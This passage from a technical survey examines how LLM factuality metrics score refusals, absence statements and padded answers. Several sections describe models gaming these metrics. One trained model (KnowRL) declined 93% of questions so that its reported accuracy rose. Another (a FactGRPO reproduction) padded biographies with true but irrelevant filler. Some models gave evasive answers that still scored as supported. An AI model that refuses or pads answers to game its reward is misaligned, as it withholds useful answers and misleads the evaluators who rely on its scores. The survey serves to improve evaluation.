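| Score 0 | 56% | 48% | Never |
| Score 1 | 76% | 88% | Whenever the answer would have contained an error |
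| Leave out | 70% | 80% | When the answer would have scored below the model's average |
| Report separately | 70%, with 20% declined | 80%, with 40% declined | Precision can rise, but so does the published refusal rate |

Scoring refusals as 0 gives them the same mark as answers in which every claim is false, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Scoring them as 1 lets a model reach 100% by refusing every question. FActScore leaves refusals out, so its score needs to be read with the refusal rate, which Min and colleagues advise publishing alongside it. F1@K gives 0 to any answer without supported claims, so it penalizes refusals even if the evaluator leaves them out when calculating precision.

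### Ragas and "nan"

Some software returns "nan" (not a number) for 0/0. In *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, Ragas user aldrinjenson (2024) reported that the library sometimes gave this result for questions that the retrieved text did not cover. A maintainer replied that this was deliberate. The maintainer's reasoning was that if someone asks where Einstein was born and the model apologises that it can't answer, the reply isn't unfaithful, so "it's not good to give it a score". Ragas's extraction prompt included a worked example in which an apology produced an empty list of statements.

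Other users on the same thread got nan for ordinary answers full of claims. One of them recorded the extraction model's output and found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had returned the right statement, then invented further questions and answers. Ragas expected a single block of structured data, so it returned nan. A nan score could therefore mean either that an answer had nothing to check or that the grader had failed.

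Averaging can hide refusals and answers with nothing to check. The pandas data library skips nan values by default when it averages a column, while NumPy's ordinary mean function returns nan if any value is nan. An evaluator should count the nan results and read some of them before averaging the rest.

The formula in Ragas's current documentation is still undefined for an answer without claims. Scoring a single refusal will show how an installed version handles this case. The result may also depend on whether the extractor recognises the refusal, which it failed to do with similar sentences in Mohammadi's pilot.

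### Answers without claims that are not refusals

The way answers without claims are scored can move a model from last place to first. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives zero precision to any answer from which VeriScore extracts no claims. The FAITH variant therefore scored 0.101 on the Alpaca-Fact instructions. Excluding those answers raised its score to 0.781, while the best of the other models scored 0.624 with such answers included.

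Dividing 0.101 by 0.781 shows that only about 13% of FAITH's answers, roughly 32 of 248, contained a claim. The 0.781 figure describes only those answers.

Most of the others were probably not refusals. FAITH had learned in training to reply in a word or two, and it declined none of the 1,000 short questions in a separate test. An extractor may find no claim in a one-word reply even when the reply is correct. A poem or a request for clarification may also contain no claims, though neither is a refusal.

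A refusal can also contain claims. When the researchers asked their FactGRPO variant for a biography of Alexandre Hohagen, the output gave the origins of his first name and surname, followed by a disclaimer that the model had no specific information about him. A grader that identifies refusals by an empty claim list would treat this as an ordinary answer and score the remarks about names.

The reward used to train FactGRPO encouraged such replies. To avoid 0/0, its factuality term adds one to the denominator:

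$$\frac{S}{N+1}$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $N$ the number of claims extracted. A plain refusal gets 0, one correct claim gets 0.50, and nine correct claims get 0.90. The Hohagen reply got 0.75. As an evaluation score, the same formula would mark down short answers that are entirely correct.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by recording separately whether an answer yields any claims and whether it declines the question. They can then inspect the answers that yield no claims but aren't refusals, because some of them will be extraction failures.

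### How leaving out refusals can reward them

KnowRL, one of the other training methods in the same study, was designed for short factual questions. The correctness part of its reward gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns an average of

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

Declining earns more whenever $p$ is below two thirds. On very hard questions, this favours declining almost everything.

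The researchers tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, using KnowRL's accuracy measure, which leaves out refusals. The table compares it with the base model. The counts of wrong answers and the accuracy over all questions are calculated from the published figures.

| | Base model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
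| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The reported accuracy nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The increase is weak evidence that KnowRL learned which questions it could answer. A model with the base model's 2% accuracy that attempted 35 questions at random would get at least two right about 15% of the time.

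But the refusals also removed 407 wrong answers, and many users would accept losing seven correct answers to avoid those. An accuracy figure that leaves out refusals doesn't show how many correct or wrong answers they removed.

The reward does not always produce this behaviour. When the researchers retrained KnowRL with the settings described in its paper, the model declined only about 0.2% of questions late in training. It declined 97% to 100% of them when the researchers used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial supervised training.

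### Reporting attempts and accuracy together

For short questions, Cheng and colleagues publish accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted ones and the share not attempted. They also combine the two accuracies in an F1 score. With $C$ correct answers from $M$ attempts at $N$ questions, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{N+M}$$

On this measure, the released KnowRL model scores 0.7%, down from the base model's 1.9%.

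The two kinds of accuracy rank OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 differently on questions that the models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted questions | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7 |

GPT-5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but its rate of wrong answers was about 10 percentage points lower. Whether that makes it better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

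The F1 score fixes how much weight that harm gets. One more attempt raises the expected score if the chance of being correct is above $C/(N+M)$, which is half the current F1. GPT-5 would therefore raise its expected score by guessing whenever it had more than about a 30% chance of being right. That threshold is probably too low in medicine or law, so the separate figures are more useful there than the combined one.

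### Disqualifying answers that avoid the question

A model can also avoid errors without openly refusing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this sentence, so it gets a perfect precision score.

The document-based FACTS test has an extra step to catch such answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three judge models to rate whether each answer sufficiently addressed the user's request. An answer that all three rated insufficient counted as inaccurate, even if the document supported everything in it. The updated test that Cheng and colleagues describe keeps this step but uses two newer judges.

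The step lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, which moved it from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental at 83.6%. That 0.7-point gap is well within the margin of error, so the step made little difference to the ranking.

It probably misses many evasive answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 labeled examples and reported false negative rates of 63% to 81%. They don't say which label counts as positive, but the small drop in scores makes sense only if it is "ineligible". On that reading, even the best judge missed 63% of the evasive answers, and requiring all three judges to agree would miss at least 81%.

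Counting a refusal as a failure is fair in this test because the people who wrote the requests made sure each one could be answered from the document. It would be unfair to a customer service assistant whose search had returned the wrong pages, because declining may then be the right response.

### Whether a refusal was warranted

Trust-Score, a measure for models that answer from retrieved documents, separately scores the decision to answer or decline. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, start with a list of correct claims for each question. They call a question answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one of those claims. A model should answer these questions and decline the others.

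The refusal part of Trust-Score is the average of two F1 scores, one for declining and one for answering:

$$F1_{RG}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{ref}+F1_{ans}\right)$$

Suppose the documents can't answer 15 of the 100 questions in the earlier example, and 12 of the model's 20 refusals were for those 15. Then 60% of its refusals were warranted, and it declined 80% of the questions it should have declined, so $F1_{ref}$ is 69%. It answered 77 of the 85 answerable questions, plus three it should have declined, so $F1_{ans}$ is 93% and the average of the two scores is 81%.

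Scoring refusals separately shows when a model looks careful only because it rarely answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted with two examples, answered 1.48% of the 948 questions in ASQA. It scored 86.50 out of 100 for how well its citations supported its statements, higher than almost every other model in the comparison, but only 28.58 for its refusals.

The refusal score depends on the share of questions that are answerable, so it needs a baseline. On ASQA, where 64% of questions are answerable, a model that declines everything scores 26.28 and one that answers everything scores 39.15. On QAMPARI, another question set, only 29.5% are answerable, and a model that declines everything scores 41.35 and one that answers everything scores 22.78. Evaluators who publish the refusal score should therefore also report the share of answerable questions.

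Open conversations have no fixed documents or lists of correct claims to check a refusal against, so someone has to judge each one. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did this for FactBench in 2024 and found that 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals were unjustified. Google has since replaced that model several times, so the figure shows only that a substantial share of a model's refusals can be mistakes.

### When to check an absence statement

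Under Trust-Score's definition, a question is answerable even if the documents cover only part of it. A model might give the tower's height correctly and add that the documents do not give its cost. If they do give the cost, the added statement is false and may stop the user from looking further.

Langfuse's rule that absence statements must not lower the score stops graders from penalizing honest admissions, but a grader that follows it and has no other check will also fail to penalize false ones. Whether a grader can check an absence statement depends on what the statement asserts.

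| Sentence | Evidence that would show it to be wrong | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know what the tower cost." | None in the documents | Refusal rate |
| "The documents do not give the cost." | A passage that gives the cost | Separate absence check |
| "Nobody recorded what the tower cost." | A reliable record of the cost | Factual precision |

"I could not find its cost in the documents" belongs with the second sentence. It may accurately report a failed search, but a user will take it to mean that the cost isn't in the documents.

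How a sentence should be scored also depends on the user's question. If someone asks whether a contract limits the seller's liability, "The contract contains no such limit" is the answer. The contract is the subject of the conversation, so the sentence is an ordinary claim and belongs in the precision score.

To check an absence statement, the grader can have a verifier look for the missing information instead of judging whether the documents support the sentence. For the Eiffel Tower, the question would be "What do these documents give as the cost of the tower?" One clear passage proves the statement false, but confirming it requires reading everything the model received. The grader should use those same documents, because if the cost is in the company's files but the search did not return it, the error is in the search, not in the model's statement.

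Evaluators should not count statements about what the documents omit toward factual precision, because a model could make any number of them. A model answering a question about a tower could add that the documents do not mention its paint, lifts or visitor numbers, and each true statement would raise its score. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting a separate error rate for these statements. If a model makes 30 and six are false, the error rate is 20%.

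## True but irrelevant, repeated or trivial claims

A model can also pad an answer with true statements about the world. Suppose the Eiffel Tower reply contained only its two correct claims and its wrong one, and the model added three sentences: "The Nile is in Egypt", "The tower was finished in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower is a structure". The first is irrelevant, the second repeats an earlier claim, and the third is trivial. A claim filter keeps all three because each can be checked against evidence. A grader that searches the web marks them supported, and the score rises from 67% to 83%, the same rise as when three pieces of commentary were marked supported.

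A grader that checks claims only against the supplied document would mark the Nile sentence unsupported, unless it accepts any claim the document doesn't contradict. It would accept the repeated date either way.

A claim filter misses irrelevant, repeated and trivial claims because it examines only the statement itself. Judging relevance requires the question, detecting repetition requires the rest of the answer, and judging triviality requires knowing what the user already knows.

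### SAFE's relevance check

In SAFE's last step before verification, a language model decides whether each extracted claim is worth checking. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's paper justifies this step with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that includes a sentence about the Nile. They never saw a model include such an unrelated sentence in their own experiments.

In the test on five texts, the check, which is meant to catch true claims on the wrong subject, removed only relevant claims and statements that make no real claim, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace". The five texts may not have contained any true claims on the wrong subject.

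Song and colleagues' published example of a wrong removal is debatable. Someone asked what richly decorated castles looked like inside and whether a few were especially beautiful. The reply named Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE discarded the claim that it was built from 1232 to 1239. They call the claim relevant because the castle answers part of the question, but the construction date doesn't describe the interior.

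An evaluator therefore has to decide how closely a claim must relate to the question. For biographies, the annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* accepted any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy as relevant. They were instructed to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. This favours removing claims, which suits a study of filler but would exclude some useful detail from a general evaluation.

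A relevance check also can't detect repetition, because it considers one claim at a time. The extractor itself can create the repetition. From one text, SAFE's extractor extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. All four are relevant to a question about the house, and if the last is true, so are the others. VeriScore's extractor made a similar mistake with a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, listing twice that she was a community leader, once with "an" instead of "a". The grader marked both claims supported.

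### How Core selects claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, designed a filter for repeated and trivial claims. Core runs between extraction and verification, and works with any extractor:

1. The evaluator, or a language model, lists generic statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind. For biographies these include "is a person", "exists" and "breathes".
2. A model estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given each generic statement. The less likely the claim, the more weight it gets.
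3. Another model finds pairs of claims in which one implies the other. Core can keep only one claim from each pair.
4. The same kind of model checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. A minimum share of the selected claims must pass.
5. Core selects the permitted combination with the highest total weight and sends it to the verifier.

The weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = \min_{h}\,\left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

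where $h$ runs over the generic statements. If $x_i$ is 1 when Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the selection maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever } i \text{ implies } j \text{ or } j \text{ implies } i$$

together with the minimum from step 4.

Suppose an extractor lists "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", "The Eiffel Tower was completed" and "The Eiffel Tower exists". Each implies the ones after it, so Core can keep only one. If the model rates their probabilities at 0.01, 0.95 and 1, the weights are 4.6, 0.05 and 0, and Core keeps the first claim. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also excluded any claim that followed from a generic statement, even if it duplicated no other claim.

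The weights also stop a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. An answer that includes both "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" always contains one true claim out of two. If the extractor also lists the combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects it because it is the least likely. That claim is false, so the score is 0 instead of 50%.

To show why graders need such a filter, Jiang and colleagues compared two prompts about the footballer Adil Rami. An ordinary biography from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 81.5% for factual precision. They then asked the model to state something obviously true about him and "Repeat that fact multiple times in paraphrased sentences." It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. These claims are all true, so the response scored 100%.

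They also trained two models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 (a much weaker model from 2019), to write this way. The table shows FActScore results for biographies.

| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
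| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored poorly, perhaps because repetition only helps if the model can produce at least one correct fact about the person. SAFE was no more robust, scoring Mistral's trivial biographies at 84.8% and its ordinary ones at 61.7%. The trivial statements were about the right person, so a relevance check was unlikely to remove them.

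In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core also changes the scores of ordinary answers. The score for Mistral's medical answers under SAFE fell from 83.4% to 71.3% with Core, so scores with Core can't be compared with scores without it. Some of the claims it removed may have been useful. In the hand check of medical replies described earlier, Core removed 9 of 28 valid claims.

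Core's basic weight does not screen out irrelevant claims either. "The Nile is in Egypt" doesn't repeat anything in the Eiffel Tower reply and is hard to guess from "The Eiffel Tower exists", so it would get a high weight. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional setting that sets a claim's weight to 0 if a language model judges the sentence it came from irrelevant.

Pham and colleagues use a simpler test for trivial sentences, which is to run the verifier with the user's question in place of the evidence. If someone asks about a song, the question alone supports "The song was released", so the sentence adds nothing. The test needs one extra verifier call per sentence and no list of generic statements.

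| Filter | Irrelevant claims | Repeated claims | Trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim filter | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| SAFE's relevance check | Can remove them, along with relevant ones | Keeps them | Removes some tautologies |
| Core | Removes them only with the optional setting | Removes them | Removes them |
| Question-only test | Usually keeps them | Keeps them | Removes those the question already implies |

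### Giving important claims more weight

Some graders keep every claim but count the important ones more. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets there are. An answer that gets the number wrong can have the same precision as one that gets the number right but mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives each claim a weight $\omega_i$ and defines precision as

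$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{supported}} \omega_i}{\sum_{i} \omega_i}$$

Suppose an answer makes two relevant claims, one of them false, and adds eight true but irrelevant ones. Ordinary precision is 90%. If each relevant claim has a weight of 1 and each irrelevant claim a weight of 0.1, weighted precision is 1.8/2.8, or 64%. If the irrelevant claims have no weight, it is 50%. Low weights reduce the inflation but do not remove it. *Beyond Precision* applies importance weights to recall, which shows when an answer has left out a central fact, but its precision still counts every claim equally.

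### What happens when the score becomes a reward

Padding matters more when developers use a factuality score to train a model, because training favours whatever raises the score. FactGRPO, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards each answer with

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims among the $T$ that VeriScore extracts. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control the influence of detail and of the judge's preference.

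The first term is the main one, and another supported claim always increases it:

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}-\frac{S}{T+1}=\frac{T+1-S}{(T+1)(T+2)}>0$$

A claim doesn't have to answer the question to count as supported. An answer with three supported claims out of ten scores 3/11, or 0.27. Adding twenty true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 23/31, or 0.74.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces FactGRPO and includes several answers that benefited in this way. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The answer earned 0.93 on the main term, a score that requires at least 13 supported claims. A claim filter wouldn't help, because it would remove the admission of ignorance and keep the general facts.

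| Biography requested | What the model wrote about instead | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

These answers came from a first run in which the researchers left out the judge term. When they repeated the training with the full reward, the average reward still rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. The judge term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

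The reward gives credit for filler, but this doesn't prove that training added any. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained at least one filler claim, and FactGRPO was at the low end with 36%. Based on the average numbers of supported claims before and after the relevance filter, filler made up about 11% of FactGRPO's supported claims on biographies, compared with 12% for the untrained model. On the Alpaca-Fact instructions, the shares were 25% and 20%. These figures probably overstate filler, since the relevance labels mark too many claims as irrelevant, but they show no consistent increase after training.

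The reproduction also ran for only 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. The reproduction therefore can't show whether a fully trained model would learn to write more filler, or whether the judge term would prevent it.

### The original safeguard

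FactGRPO describes this problem in an early experiment, where a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. The judge term was added to discourage such answers, and FactGRPO tests different combinations of terms on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

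| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision but the worst answers. The researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and detail. The published model's reward uses precision and the judge. Compared with the untrained model, its precision is 23.1 points higher, it makes 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly prefers its answers.

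This is good evidence that the judge term helps, although it can add at most 0.1 to the reward. Training compares several answers to the same question, so 0.1 can determine which of two answers with similar precision scores higher, but it can't make up for a large difference. An answer about the right person that wins the comparison needs 0.83 on the main term to match the 0.93 that the Suarez answer earned. For an obscure person, a model may be unable to produce such an answer.

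The win rate is also an indirect measure of filler, because a judge can prefer an answer for its style or completeness even if it contains irrelevant facts. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant facts remained, and it had no human evaluation.

### Rewards that do not pay for each claim

Chen and colleagues replace the score with a single reward for the whole answer, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Adding claims to an answer that already earns 1 cannot raise its reward, so the model no longer has an incentive to add filler.

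The reward still favours saying less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, while one with five claims has a 77% chance. The reward also doesn't test for relevance. The Suarez answer would get a reward of 1 if its facts about garden designers were correct, and "I don't know" would also get 1.

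The results were better than this suggests. Training cut the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but hardly changed the number of correct claims (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, went from 54.7 to 53.9. With VeriScore as the reward, the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2, and Chen and colleagues found that the model had turned to irrelevant facts and trivially true statements. They don't describe a judge term in their VeriScore reward, so this isn't a direct comparison with the full FactGRPO reward.

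Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the good result depended on more than looking for contradictions. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, instead of judging the whole answer at once, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

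Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to reward the content a question calls for. For each question, two language models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and a third merged the two checklists. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. Their all-or-nothing reward is stricter than the one Chen and colleagues used, because an answer fails if it contains any unsupported sentence, even one that nothing contradicts.

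| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. Adding terms for detail and relevance, adapted from FactGRPO, raised the number of claims again but did not restore coverage. The last reward improved on the untrained model in both support and coverage. A checklist about Diego Suarez would give no credit for facts about garden designers, so this reward removes most of the incentive to write filler. However, it requires a checklist for every training question,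 and the model can learn to satisfy the checklist with invented details, as the results for the checklist alone suggest. The coverage figures also somewhat overstate the benefit of the checklist rewards, since the researchers used the same kind of checklist for training and evaluation.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines an all-or-nothing check with a graded score. The graded score gives 0.5 to a response that answers the question and adds some relevant information. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, addresses repetition by weighting claims by how much meaning they carry.

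Pham and colleagues reward a sentence only if the supplied passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and the question alone doesn't imply it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied or empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. An ordinary reward for the share of supported sentences had cut Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 74 words to 14. With the restricted reward, the models wrote more supported sentences of their own in all 20 combinations of model and question set, with a median increase of 46%. The share of their own sentences that the passages didn't support fell by a median of 38%.

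This reward removes the incentive to write trivial sentences, but it doesn't test for relevance or repetition. A sentence about garden designers would get full credit if the passages supported it, and so would a second sentence making the same point. The risk is smaller than with a web search, because irrelevant facts get credit only if the retrieved passages contain them.

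## Testing a claim filter and reporting the score

A claim filter can mistakenly keep commentary or remove claims, and both mistakes change the score. Even a filter that makes few mistakes can leave the score further from the correct value than no filter would, so evaluators need to test the filter separately.

### A filter that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a model's answers break down into 100 statements. Eighty are claims, and the evidence supports 60 of them. The other 20 are commentary, and the verifier marks them all as supported. The raw score is 80%, and the right score is 60 of 80, or 75%.

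A filter then removes 18 of the 20 pieces of commentary and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 claims. It has classified 90% of each group correctly, and 74 statements remain. The new score depends on which 8 claims it removed.

| The 8 lost claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | (52 + 2) of 74 | 73% |
| Typical (6 supported, 2 unsupported) | (54 + 2) of 74 | 76% |
| All unsupported | (60 + 2) of 74 | 84% |

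In the last case the filtered score is 9 points too high, compared with 5 for the raw score. Losing only unsupported claims is an extreme case, but a filter could easily lose them at a higher rate than supported ones. Vague and opinionated claims are hard to recognise as claims, and evidence is less likely to support them.

### Extractors compared with human labels

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* measures both kinds of mistake. Three annotators, including one of the researchers, labeled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers according to whether they contained a factual claim. In the final sample, 63% of sentences contained one. The researchers ran six methods on the sentences, all with GPT-4o. Two of them, AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, only classify sentences. The other four extract claims, and the researchers counted a sentence as kept if the method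 returned at least one claim from it.

| Method | Sentences with a claim that it kept | Sentences without a claim that it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% |

Out of every 100 sentences, 63 contain a claim and 37 do not. SAFE's extractor keeps about 35 of the 37, while VeriScore's keeps one but drops 20 of the 63. Claimify wrongly keeps about four sentences and wrongly drops about four. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake. SAFE's extractor classifies about 65% of sentences correctly, barely more than the 63% it would get by keeping everything.

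Claimify's designers ran this comparison themselves, on one set of answers. The sentences without a claim also include opinions and advice, so the last column does not measure commentary alone.

Counting whole sentences also misses mistakes within them. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", an extractor could list only that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes. It would get full credit for keeping the sentence, even though it dropped both numbers and kept an opinion. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o split sentences into pieces of information and check each piece. By this measure, VeriScore's extractor captured 56.1% of the verifiable pieces and Claimify captured 87.6%. A test of an extractor should likewise use labels for pieces of sentences, especially if many sentences mix commentary with claims.

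### What gets past a filter

Two annotators agreed that 82.6% of the units remaining after VERIFY's type filter were verifiable and self-contained. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues based this figure on 4,467 units from 160 answers.

The other 17.4% included commentary, such as "I can provide you with some examples", but also claims such as "She won the best actress award", which has an unclear pronoun and an unnamed award. They also included units that only one of the two annotators rejected.

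The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by labeling at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If the annotators rejected units about equally often, the published figures imply that they agreed on about 90% of the units, compared with 78% by chance. Both would have rejected about 7% of the units, and they would have disagreed on about 10%. Many rejections are therefore matters of judgment, and an evaluator can't expect a filter to agree with one annotator much more often than a second annotator does.

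In the audit of 300 VeriScore claims described earlier, from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, both annotators also judged that 24 (8%) were not claims. The researchers had balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims, and between claims that their relevance filter kept and removed. The sample therefore contains more removed claims than a random one would, so the 8% can't be applied to VeriScore's claims overall.

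The audit also tested the relevance filter. Where the two annotators agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Because the annotators chose "irrelevant" when unsure, the true figure for removed claims may be lower than 55%.

Such a filter loses more relevant claims the more statements it removes. If it removes 100 of 1,000 statements, 45 of them are relevant, or about 5% of all the relevant claims. If it removes 300, 135 are relevant, or about 16%.

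Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, also measured missing claims. Ten annotators corrected the lists of claims that FaStfact's extractor had produced from 400 answers. The lists averaged about 17 claims, of which the annotators left 14.8 unchanged, revised 0.9 and removed 1.2. They also added an average of 2.2 claims per answer. So about 7% of the listed claims should not have been there, and about 12% of the claims in the corrected lists had been missing from the originals. Wan and colleagues describe the removed claims as redundant, so the 7% does not measure how often the extractor listed commentary. Starting from FaStfact's lists may also have made the annotators more likely to accept them.

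The same study shows why evaluators should test each type of question separately. On a variant of F1@K, FaStfact's average score was 0.780, close to the 0.792 calculated from the human annotations. But compared with those annotations, it scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522) and answers to HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions and writing tasks, too low (0.774 against 0.889). These errors, which came from both extraction and verification, largely cancelled out in the average.

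An audit can also give an excellent result without testing whether the extracted claims are commentary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports an audit in which two of the researchers checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer, 13 that needed more context and three that the extractor had missed. These results show that the extractor represented the answers accurately, but "The assistant is happy to help" would also pass the checks if the answer had offered help.

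### Whether models follow a written definition

Adding a longer definition of a claim to the prompt can make a filter worse. In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Majer and Šnajder (2024) tested prompts that ranged from a one-line question to nearly complete annotation guidelines with examples. The table gives F1 scores for finding factual claims in two sets of sentences, ClaimBuster (from US presidential debates) and PoliClaim (from governors' speeches).

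| Model | ClaimBuster, short prompt | ClaimBuster, full guidelines | PoliClaim, short prompt | PoliClaim, full guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.833 | 0.919 | 0.844 | 0.563 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.853 | 0.872 | 0.707 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.677 | 0.702 | 0.812 | 0.651 |

The full guidelines helped all three models on ClaimBuster. On PoliClaim they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt the other two, and GPT-4 Turbo scored below 0.78, the score for calling every sentence a claim. Current models probably follow long definitions better, and political speeches differ from chat answers. Still, the results are a good reason to retest a prompt whenever the model or the type of text changes.

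### Labeling a sample by hand

To measure both kinds of mistake, an evaluator can take one sample from the statements the filter kept and another from those it removed. Two people label each sampled statement as a claim or commentary. They see the surrounding sentences but not the filter's decision or the verifier's verdict. If the extraction step also removes non-claims, there is no list of removed statements, so the annotators have to read the original answers and mark any claims the extractor missed.

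The evaluator should also run the verifier on the removed statements, because the example above shows that the effect on the score depends on whether the lost claims were supported. After scaling the sample counts up to the full set of answers, the corrected precision is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{s - s_c + s_l}{k - k_c + l}$$

where the filter kept $k$ statements and the verifier marked $s$ of them supported. Of those, $k_c$ were commentary, and $s_c$ of that commentary was marked supported. The filter also removed $l$ claims by mistake, and $s_l$ of them were supported. If the filter lost eight unsupported claims, this gives (62 − 2 + 0)/(74 − 2 + 8) = 60/80, which is the right score of 75%.

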